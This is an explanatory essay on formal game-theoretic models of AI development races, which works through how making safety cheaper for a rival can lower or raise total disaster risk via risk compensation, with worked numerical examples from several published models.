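# Making Safety Cheaper for a Rival: What Formal Models of AI Races Predict

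## How an AI race model works and where the cost of safety enters

A race model is a mathematical game in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of being first. The competitors may be companies or states, and the prize is usually an AI system powerful enough to give whoever builds it first a large advantage. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) bases its AI model partly on that work. The loser of a patent race wastes its research budget. AI race models add the risk of a shared disaster, in which the winner's carelessly built system may ruin the winner, the loser and people who never took part.

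These models bear on whether a company or defence ministry that finds a better way to test AI systems for dangerous faults (the helper) should share it with a rival (the recipient). The recipient could then be careful at a lower cost, and the helper would benefit from that care because a disaster would hit both. But the recipient might also use the saving to go faster. The cost of safety is the performance, time or money that a competitor gives up for a given reduction in its chance of causing a disaster, and the helper lowers that cost for the recipient.

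### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. It models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, which represents the talent, money and other resources that would set its pace if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score, which later authors call its performance, is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

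After a team wins the race, its system works with probability s, the team's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The disaster hits every team equally, and the losers' precautions do not affect its probability. Total risk, the probability that the race ends in a disaster once every team has adjusted its choices, is therefore one minus the winner's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's safe win is for the team relative to a shared disaster. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a firm regards another firm's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues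 leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A team that dreads disaster may still cut its own safety, because doing so raises its chance of winning. Suppose two teams have the same safety level, s, and neither knows which is more capable, so each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, disaster becomes more likely by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. But the cut also raises its score. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum µ, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The team therefore gains from the cut whenever s × e/µ is greater than one half.

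As an illustration, with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose µ is 1 and enmity is 0.8. At full safety, the gain from a small cut in safety is 0.8 per unit and the loss is 0.5, so both teams cut. They stop at a safety level of 0.625, where gain and loss balance, and the race then has a 37.5% chance of ending in disaster. Each team's expected payoff falls from 0.6, when both were fully safe, to 0.375. Neither team can fix this alone, because returning to full safety would mainly raise its rival's chance of winning.

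In game theory, a player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other player is doing. A game is in equilibrium when every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching equilibrium through a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the other's cuts, until cutting further no longer benefits either team.

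The same logic works slightly differently when both sides know who is ahead. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by a gap Δ. The laggard can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If it overtakes, it gets almost s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader anticipates this and sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake, or at 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity e.

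If the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8 (again, illustrative numbers), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. It wins the race and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The danger comes from the leader's own system, but the leader accepts that risk because the laggard is willing to gamble. A larger gap makes the leader safer, and more enmity makes it less safe. Knowledge of the gap also affects safety, and more information sometimes makes the race more dangerous.

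### Luck, and who can cause the disaster

In this model the better score wins for certain, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the subtraction and the payoffs but let luck in. Two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

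Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, which has its own symbol in the paper. The number m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. Under this formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

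Emery-Xu and colleagues give a good historical example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. With that much uncertainty, nobody could say how much a little more capability would help, and scientists kept publishing fission results in open journals. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the path was clearer, and the American government spent heavily to speed up the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they treat participants' expressions of certainty as a rough sign of it.

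Models also differ in which competitors can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which the risk also depends partly on the loser's safety, and other models let any competitor cause a disaster at any time. This matters when deciding whether to help a rival with safety. In a winner-only model, a rival that is sure to lose adds no direct risk, however unsafe its system is, though it can still frighten the leader into taking less care.

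### The safety tax

Before most of these models existed, AI researchers already called the cost of safety the alignment tax or safety tax. An aligned system is one that does what people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. It calls "tax" slightly misleading, since the cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. At one extreme there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system destroys all its usefulness. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* reports that the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes finding ways to get developers to pay the tax from finding ways to reduce it. Giving a rival better safety methods is a way to reduce it.

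In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. One can measure it by the extra computing needed to regain that ability. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the researcher time, computing and human feedback that go into alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that this tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model can be released. The training steps that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant took about nine months the first time, and Leike thought OpenAI could later do the same in three.

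These figures are old and rough, but they show that the parts of the tax can change separately. A developer might spend more money on safety and lose less time, or the reverse. Some taxes were negative. Most of OpenAI's customers, for example, preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. The tax can also change as systems improve. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets it vary with capability, so it might be low for today's systems and very high for their successors. A race model that uses a single number for the tax leaves out that possibility.

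### Three ways to write cheaper safety

Models of AI races usually represent the safety-performance tradeoff as a curve showing the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares it to the tradeoff between risk and return in investing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), an unfinished working paper on races between states, gives an example from the Cold War. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a communications failure could not stop them. He knowingly accepted a higher risk of unintended nuclear war, which was a move along the curve from safety towards performance.

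A better safety method moves the curve itself. Modellers have written this down in at least three ways, and they don't all behave alike.

One way to make safety cheaper is to lower the probability of disaster at a given level of performance, as Stafford and colleagues do. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state may wait, field the most capable version it can build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. They call the probability of disaster from fielding the most capable version the full implementation risk. Cheaper safety lowers this risk. As a military illustration (not theirs in this form), suppose a new test method exposes targeting faults that older trials missed in a swarm of autonomous drones, and engineers fix them. The swarm is as fast and lethal as before and arrives on the same date, but its chance of starting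 an accidental war drops from, say, 30% to 20%. The state has given up no performance, and its most dangerous option has become more attractive.

Another is to make safety work itself cheaper or more productive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each competitor buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety output is

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

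where X is the computing spent on safety, p is the performance of the system, and A is the productivity of safety work. The exponent α says how well safety scales with computing, and θ says how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Here s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so s = 1 means an even chance and s = 2 means two chances in three. A better method raises A. Imagine a system that reads intelligence data for signs of an attack, and a simulator that generates thousands of realistic false alarms to test it on, which analysts used to write by hand. If A doubles and α is one half, the ministry can keep its old level of safety with a quarter of the safety computing. (The example is invented; the arithmetic follows from the formula.) It may leave the other three quarters where they were and enjoy a safer system. It may also move them into performance.

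Jensen and colleagues mostly study the price of computing rather than safety methods. A fall in that price makes safety cheaper, but it makes performance cheaper by the same amount, so their results may not apply to safety methods.

The remaining way is to reduce the speed lost by acting safely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play simplified race games, includes a very basic version of this loss. In each round, a company that plays safe pays a cost and advances one step, while a company that plays unsafe advances one and a half. Reducing the loss would raise the safe step from 1 towards 1.5. (In that game the risk falls only on the company that takes it, so it isn't a shared-disaster model, and only its way of representing the cost of safety carries over.) For a military case, suppose a navy must recertify an undersea drone after every software update, and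 a new procedure cuts the time this takes from three months to three weeks. The new procedure makes the drone no safer than the old one did, but it gives the navy less reason to skip recertification.

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not vary the cost of safety directly, since each unit of safety always lowers the score, c − s, by one unit. If the score is instead c − ks, where k is the score lost per unit of safety, the leader's equilibrium safety becomes Δ/(ke). This is a mild extension of the model because raising µ already has much the same effect. Bova and colleagues interpret a high µ as meaning that firms sacrifice a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety. In the example above, with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, reducing k from 1 to 0.75 for both sides raises the leader's safety from one half to two thirds.

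On a smooth curve, the drone swarm and the navy's recertification look the same, because shifting the curve allows more safety at the old performance or more performance at the old safety. They differ in which choices the modeller lets the competitors make afterwards. With c − ks, a lower k narrows the advantage of cutting corners. With Stafford and colleagues' risk numbers, cheaper safety lowers the penalty for fielding the riskiest version without reducing its advantage. Saying that "safety got cheaper" in a race model is therefore ambiguous without specifying which of these happened.

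### For both sides, or for one

Anyone describing a fall in the cost of safety should also specify whose cost falls. *Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from every team's capability in the same way. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the full implementation risk is a single number for whichever state fields the technology, so an improvement applies to both states. In Modeling Cooperation's example, researchers make a breakthrough and share it with all relevant companies and governments, so everyone knows how to make their systems safer. Most published results on cheaper safety likewise concern a publicly available method.

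Jensen and colleagues come closest to modelling one-sided help, because they allow a subsidy to go to a single competitor. But the subsidy is for computing in general, so the competitor that receives it can spend it on winning.

A scientist who publishes a safety method lowers the cost of safety for both sides, but a helper that shares a method it already uses lowers only the recipient's. The c − ks version can represent this by giving each side its own k and lowering the recipient's. The result may differ from lowering k for both sides, because the helper now races against a recipient that can reach its old score with more precautions, or a higher score with the same precautions.

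## Why cheaper safety can lower or raise total risk

A developer that receives better safety methods may keep its old plans, which lowers total risk, or it may use the resources it saves to field a faster or more powerful system. Its rival may respond by changing its own plans. Total risk can end up lower, about the same, or higher.

### Splitting the change in total risk

A formula keeps these effects apart. Write R(k, x, y) for total risk, where k is the cost of safety, x is the performance the recipient aims for and y is the performance its rival aims for. The marked letters k′, x′ and y′ stand for the same things after safety has become cheaper and both sides have reached a new equilibrium. Then

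R(k′, x′, y′) − R(k, x, y) =

[R(k′, x, y) − R(k, x, y)] (direct effect)

\+ [R(k′, x′, y) − R(k′, x, y)] (recipient's risk compensation)

\+ [R(k′, x′, y′) − R(k′, x′, y)] (rival's response).

This decomposition is an accounting identity, not a published result, and it holds for any race model. The direct effect is how much total risk would change if both sides kept aiming for their old performance. Risk compensation is the risk the recipient adds back by aiming for higher performance because its system has become safer. The rival's response is the change in risk that results from the rival changing its own plan. It may raise risk, if a frightened rival cuts corners to keep up, or lower it, if the rival has less to fear and slows down. If k falls for both sides, the rival's response also includes its own risk compensation.

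The split depends on what counts as unchanged behaviour. When the navy's recertification time falls from three months to three weeks, it could recertify its drones as often as before and get them earlier, but they would be no safer. It could instead keep the old delivery dates and recertify more often, which would make the drones safer. The formula uses the second comparison, which holds performance fixed.

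Jensen and colleagues' model can supply numbers for all three parts. Take two identical competitors, either of which can cause a disaster. Let safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, let θ be 1, and suppose that a disaster is no worse for a competitor than losing. If A, the productivity of safety work, is 3 (and the matching number for performance is 1), each side has three chances in four of avoiding a disaster of its own making, and total risk is 43.8%. Now double A for both sides. (The parameters are invented and the results follow from the model's equations. Jensen and colleagues do not report this case.)

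If neither side changed its spending, total risk would fall to 26.5%. One side's adjustment raises it to 29.8%, and the other's raises it further to 32.9%. Together, the adjustments cancel a little over a third of the direct effect, so the race is still clearly safer than it was. Each side now spends about 50% more on performance, because winning is worth more when the prize is more likely to survive, and 14% less on safety, because the next unit of safety has less danger left to remove.

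*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a similar pattern in a much more detailed model. Three identical labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Faster capability research helps a lab finish sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make each new system safe. In the baseline case, the labs put half their computing power into capability research, and the race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

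In one scenario, the risk starts at an assumed 75%, and a month of safety research comes to yield 25% more knowledge at every lab. If the labs kept their research shares unchanged, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements in the paper, up to a doubling, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so the offset in this model is never close to complete. The scenario is illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts.

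The same table also contains a case where the change in behaviour lowers risk. When safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the labs race as hard as they can, using 95% of their computing, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline makes them slow down to 50%. Labs have little reason to wait when safety research yields little, because waiting adds little protection. Better methods can make waiting worthwhile, and the slowdown then adds to the direct reduction in risk.

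The paper's experiment with restraint shows how rivals respond more clearly than its experiment with better methods, because only one lab moves first. If one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing while the other two carry on at 50%, the risk is about 61%, calculated from the model's hazard formula. The paper finds that the other two slow to 35%, which lowers the risk to 57%. But their response depends on the size of the prize. For small amounts of restraint, rivals in the model slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small.

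### A choice between two versions

Total risk rose in none of these examples. A smaller one, invented for the purpose, shows how it can.

A competitor can deploy either a cautious or a full version of its system. The cautious version wins the race with probability 0.20 and causes a disaster with probability 0.05. The full version wins with probability 0.50 and causes a disaster with probability d. In all remaining cases the rival wins safely. The competitor's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if the rival wins and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity.

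With the cautious version, the rival wins safely with probability 0.75, so the competitor expects −0.05 − 0.75e. With the full version it expects −d − (0.50 − d)e. Comparing the two, it picks the full version when

d < 0.05 + 0.30e/(1 − e).

At an enmity of 0.3 this threshold is about 0.18, and at 0.6 it is 0.50. A new safety method now lowers d and changes nothing else.

| Disaster risk of the full version | Choice and total risk at e = 0.3 | Choice and total risk at e = 0.6 |
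|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | cautious, 0.05 | full, 0.25 |
| 0.20 | cautious, 0.05 | full, 0.20 |
| 0.15 | full, 0.15 | full, 0.15 |
| 0.04 | full, 0.04 | full, 0.04 |

At an enmity of 0.3, the competitor starts with the cautious version. Cutting d from 0.25 to 0.20 changes nothing, because the full version is still too dangerous for it. Cutting d to 0.15 makes the competitor switch to the full version, and total risk triples from 0.05 to 0.15. The whole increase is risk compensation. The direct effect is zero because the method improved a system that nobody was using. The competitor gains very little from the switch, as its expected payoff rises from −0.275 to −0.255. If the rival has the same enmity, its expected payoff drops from −0.11 to −0.30, because it is now more likely to lose and more likely to suffer a disaster. Total risk ends up lower than at the start only if d falls below 0.05.

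A competitor with an enmity of 0.6 already uses the full version when d is 0.25, so it can't switch to a riskier one. Every cut in d lowers total risk by the same amount.

The more hostile competitor reliably becomes safer because it was taking five times the risk to begin with and the improvement reaches the system it actually fields. In this example, any improvement lowers risk when enmity is above 0.4, but a modest improvement to the full version can raise risk when enmity is below that.

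The result also depends on which version a new method improves. Suppose the method leaves the full version's d at 0.25 but raises the cautious version's chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.40. The hostile competitor now expects −0.38 from the cautious version and −0.40 from the full one, so it switches to the cautious version, and total risk falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

The example is crude. The rival never responds, and the competitor has only two versions to choose from, though a real one might advance in smaller steps. The competitor also chooses only once, whereas the states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait.

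### Which systems the improvement reaches

Something similar happens when competitors can choose any point on a smooth curve. The outcome then depends on whether the improvement makes the next step in performance more or less dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be extended so that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k units. Lowering k helps the most cautious teams most, because they lose less speed to their precautions, while a team that takes none remains exactly as fast and as dangerous as before. Consider the two evenly matched teams described earlier, which do not know which is ahead, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.8. If k falls from 1 to 0.8 for both, their equilibrium safety rises from 0.625 to 0.78, and total risk falls from 37.5% to 21.9%. The score each team gives up for safety, k × s, stays at 0.625. There is no risk compensation in this case, because cutting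 safety by one unit now gains a team only 0.8 units of score.

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) models one lab with no race. The lab chooses a level of capability, C, after people outside the lab have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability that the system causes no catastrophe is exp(−C/S), so a system with zero capability poses no risk whatever S is, and safety work does more good the more capable the system is. The lab gets C + v if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, where v is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab maximizes its expected payoff by choosing C = S − v, or C = 0 if S is less than v.

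If v is 0, the lab raises C in proportion to S, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If v is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. For example, if v is 1, the lab deploys nothing when S is 1, and survival is certain. When S is 2, it deploys a system and the chance of survival is 61%. When S is 4, the chance is 47%. The lab prefers each outcome to the one before, much as people who would never have boarded the Wright brothers' aeroplane will board a modern one.

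Trammell describes safety work in this model as a fall in the price of capability, which leads the lab to choose more of it. The result does not depend on that exact curve. If survival is instead 1 − C²/S and v is 0, the lab chooses a level of C that gives a two-thirds chance of survival, whatever S is. Trammell's test is whether the gain from safety work grows as capability rises.

This result also depends on the model's assumption that the lab's gains from capability never run out. Suppose, again as an illustration, that v stays at 1 but C cannot go above 3. More safety work then lowers the chance of survival until S reaches 4, where C hits its limit and the chance is 47%. Beyond that point the lab cannot use further safety work to increase capability, so the chance of survival rises to 69% when S is 8 and 78% when S is 12.

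A commenter on Trammell's essay objected that AI developers were showing no meaningful restraint, meaning that they were doing nearly everything they would do if safety were no concern. He argued that developers already going as fast as they can have no extra risk to take, so safety work would be purely good. Trammell largely agreed that this was the situation in 2024, but he expected restraint to grow as systems became more dangerous and more valuable, and risk compensation to grow with it. The commenter added that a lot of technical safety work also helps people agree on how large the risks are. That could protect against the one developer who underestimates the risks and presses ahead, a benefit that a model with a single well-informed lab cannot include.

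### The safety-performance tradeoff model

*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* models risk compensation in an AI race. It is an August 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The fullest public account of the model is a web app and the accompanying announcement from Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager. The announcement presents the results in words and curves, without proofs.

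The paper opens with a puzzle in which companies deploy systems as risky as before, some years after researchers shared a safety breakthrough with everyone. Because the breakthrough is public, the result applies to cheaper safety for both sides.

A safety breakthrough shifts the safety-performance tradeoff curve up, so a system with the same performance as before is safer. But the new curve also offers more performance for a given loss of safety, so each company moves along it towards faster and riskier systems, partly because its competitors are doing the same. This can cancel the whole safety gain. According to Modeling Cooperation, such risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. For AI, competition makes losing the entire benefit a serious possibility.

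The companies can turn safety improvements into more performance only up to a limit, called the performance boundary in the model, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. For competitors at the boundary, every safety improvement therefore lowers total risk. The hostile competitor in the two-version example is in this position, and so is Trammell's lab once it reaches its limit on C.

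One of the app's curves shows total safety as high-performing systems become easier to make safe. The curve is flat at first because companies convert each small improvement into performance. It starts to rise only once safety is easy enough for them to reach the boundary. A small breakthrough may therefore leave total safety unchanged but bring the companies closer to the point where the next one helps. Measuring total risk after each breakthrough would miss this benefit.

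Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, since such companies are probably already at the boundary. Somewhat careful companies, however, have been holding back, and a small improvement gives them a reason to stop holding back. Only the largest improvements are sure to make them safer in equilibrium.

The announcement qualifies this in two ways. First, the model treats the boundary as fixed, but a safety improvement might help researchers invent technologies that push it outwards. Some risk compensation would then return even at the boundary, though probably less than among companies far from it. Second, total risk can end up higher than without the improvement, but in this model only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation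 calls both assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

In the two-version example, total risk tripled without any special formula for winning because the improvement reached only the riskiest option and there were no intermediate options. Trammell's model gets a similar result from gains that have no limit. These are strong assumptions too. In the smoother models with a more realistic contest, competitors' responses offset roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the direct effect. So for a safety method that works on ordinary systems as well as the most advanced ones, the best guess from these models is that competitors will offset part of the benefit, and an increase in total risk is the exception.

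That guess is weaker for a method used mainly to make an unacceptable system acceptable. Suppose a test finds faults only in the most powerful military systems, which a cautious government has so far refused to field. That test looks more like the two-version example than like a seat belt. The announcement lists the opposite kind of method, a safety insight that does not scale with performance, among the ways safety research can reduce risk. Such a method makes modest systems safer without making dangerous ones more attractive.

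### Risk compensation on the roads

Researchers have measured risk compensation on the roads for decades. In 1968 the American road-safety agency issued 29 standards for new cars, covering features such as seat belts. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had offset most of the benefit by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about the same worry in HIV prevention, says that later work showed his results were wrong. Some people still call risk compensation the Peltzman effect.

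A review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, found that changes in behaviour sometimes offset the intended effects of safety measures. Researchers had shown this for several measures, both in how individual road users behaved and in overall accident risk. The review does not support the claim that behavioural changes always cancel the benefit.

Studies of helmets show how mixed the evidence is. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, summarises them. One study found that helmets made no difference to how fast cyclists rode. Another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. Cyclists who reported always wearing a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who reported going without, although this could reflect who chooses to wear one. Motorcyclists with helmets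 tended to speed. Yet a meta-analysis of injuries found that helmets benefited cyclists, with limited evidence of any harm, so any extra risk-taking left most of the protection in place.

The smoother race models predict roughly the same partial offset for AI. But a competitor in an AI race has more to gain from going faster than a commuter who saves a few minutes, and it bears a smaller share of the risk itself.

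Motor racing is a closer comparison because drivers are trying to beat each other. *Notes on risk compensation* reports that the evidence for a large compensation effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Experiments on contests are consistent with this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found people often take more risk when doing so improves their position relative to others, and when the winner takes more of the prize. The paper adds that such studies rarely look at repeated technology races, in which risky choices both speed up progress and increase danger over time. The studies are therefore only suggestive evidence for AI.

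A commuter wants to arrive quickly, but a competitor also wants to arrive before someone else. Competitors also respond to each other's speed, which hardly happens among commuters, since other drivers do not speed up to stop one from arriving first. And in a shared disaster, much of the harm from extra speed falls on others. In the three-lab model, each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research creates.

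Risk compensation can also happen without a race. Modeling Cooperation says it can be worrying even then, especially where nobody regulates the technology and much of the harm falls on outsiders. In the three-lab model, even a common rule that sets one pace for everyone allows faster research when safety methods improve. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the best common research share rises from 0.06% to 0.22% of computing, and the risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Racing labs also speed up after the same improvement, and their risk ends up at 66%. Most of the gap between 66% and 4.9% existed before the improvement.

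## How large a safety improvement must be in a race between states

In the two-version example, a modest safety improvement tripled total risk, but the rival never responded and the competitor chose only once. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect in a fuller model, where two states watch each other's progress and can wait for the technology to become safer. Any safety improvement in their model reaches both states, so the results apply to published methods, not to help given to a single rival.

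### The rules of the race

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. The numerical examples set this chance at 25%, so moving up a level takes four periods on average.

At the start of each period, both states simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 can deploy only a level 1 version, which it barely understands. A state at level 2 can deploy a level 2 version, or a level 1 version that it now understands better. A full deployment uses the most capable version the state can build, and a cautious deployment uses a version one level below. For example, an army that has just learned to build drone swarms is at level 1. At level 2 it can field a larger, faster swarm, or the older design without the faults it has since found.

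A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. A new weapon might not work in combat, for example. In the examples, a level 2 version fails harmlessly 5% of the time and a level 1 version 50% of the time. If a full deployment has a 20% risk of disaster and a cautious one has a 5% risk, a leader at level 2 wins 75% of the time by deploying fully and 45% of the time by cautiously deploying a level 1 version. A laggard at level 1 can only deploy fully, which has the same 20% risk of disaster but wins 30% of the time.

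If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides who goes first. A state that expects its rival to be reckless has a reason to deploy a powerful version, because winning ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology. It cannot cause a disaster, and it is certain to win unless its rival has also reached level 3. As in the two-version example, a state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. Enmity (e) is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

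Waiting can benefit the leader, since reaching level 3 lets it win safely, but waiting also gives the rival time to catch up. If a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1 both wait, the leader reaches level 3 first 57% of the time, and the laggard catches up to level 2 the other 43%.

### A race with low enmity

In their first numerical example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and start with one state ahead. They keep the risk of a cautious deployment at 5% and vary the risk of a full deployment.

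When a full deployment has more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state ever deploys fully. The leader and the laggard both wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy cautiously. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys cautiously at once, and both would deploy fully if they became tied. Below about 17%, both deploy fully at every stage.

The paper plots total risk but doesn't list the values, so the total-risk percentages here are calculated from its rules and parameters. The same calculation puts the two steps at 17% and 21%, close to the published figures. When full-deployment risk is above the upper step, total risk is 3.7%, which is the laggard's 43% chance of catching up multiplied by the 8.7% chance that a cautious race between tied states ends in disaster. Total risk is 9–10% when full-deployment risk is between the steps, and rises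 to 18% when full-deployment risk is just below 17%.

The upper step occurs when full deployment becomes safe enough that tied states would choose it for its better chance of winning, which makes a tie much more dangerous. The leader was willing to wait while a tie would have been fairly safe, but now it deploys its cautious version early, hoping to end the race before the laggard catches up. The leader takes this new risk because full deployment has become safer, even though the cautious version is exactly as risky as before.

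At the lower step, the laggard stops waiting and deploys fully, because it would probably lose by waiting and a gamble with a 17% risk of disaster is now slightly better. The leader then deploys fully as well, since the more capable version goes first. The volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* were less patient than the model's laggard, and took the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

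Once full-deployment risk falls below 17%, no state can become bolder, so every further improvement lowers total risk. Total risk is then about 1.07 times the risk of one full deployment, or 10.7% when that risk is 10%. But the model requires a full deployment to be riskier than a cautious one, so full-deployment risk cannot fall below 5%, and total risk stays above 5%. In this example, therefore, improving full deployments alone cannot make the race as safe as it was when they were too dangerous to use.

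A safety improvement may also leave both states worse off by their own standards, even though each responds as well as it can to the other. If full-deployment risk falls from 25% to 15%, the leader's expected payoff drops from −0.10 to −0.17 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41. Both would have preferred the technology to stay too dangerous to use.

### A race between bitter rivals

The paper's other example raises only enmity, to 0.6. Losing now hurts more, so both steps move to higher levels of risk, about 31% and 34% by the same calculation. The table compares total risk in the two races.

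| Risk of a full deployment | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

If a safety method cuts full-deployment risk from 25% to 15%, total risk rises from 3.7% to 16.0% between the calmer rivals and falls from 26.7% to 16.0% between the bitter ones. As in the two-version example, the calmer pair's increase comes entirely from risk compensation. The bitter pair were already deploying fully, so they get the full direct effect.

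Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety improvements are more likely to reduce risk when enmity is high. In these examples, every improvement helps the bitter pair once full-deployment risk is below about 31%. For the calmer pair, the threshold is 17%. But bitter rivals also hold back from a technology that is dangerous enough, so sharing a safety improvement can raise their total risk by making them less cautious. If full-deployment risk falls from 35% to 25%, the bitter pair's total risk more than triples, while the calmer pair's does not change.

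Stafford and colleagues find that reducing enmity between rivals never raises total risk. They suggest, for example, that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might.

### The general result

Proposition 1 of the paper covers two states already tied at level 2, when the cautious version is safe enough and works neither too rarely nor too often. Under these conditions, full-deployment risk has a threshold. Below it, total risk falls as full deployment gets safer. At or above it, total risk is constant and lower than it is just below the threshold.

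With the paper's parameters and an enmity of 0.3, the threshold for full-deployment risk is about 21% when the states are tied. An improvement that lowers full-deployment risk to just below this threshold raises total risk from 8.7% to about 22%. To bring total risk back to 8.7%, the improvement must lower full-deployment risk to about 8%.

Stafford and colleagues prove the proposition only for a tie. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of parameters, which show the same pattern. They also show that the result survives several changes to the model:

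- In one extension, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. States no longer have a reason to deploy early to stop a rival's recklessness, but they still want to win, and Proposition 1 still holds. The paper's historical example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.
- In another, the technology never becomes fully safe, so a full deployment at level 3 is as risky as at any other level, though more likely to work. Total risk still peaks at a middling level of full-deployment risk.
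- The proposition also holds with more than two states.

### Why the increase may be smaller

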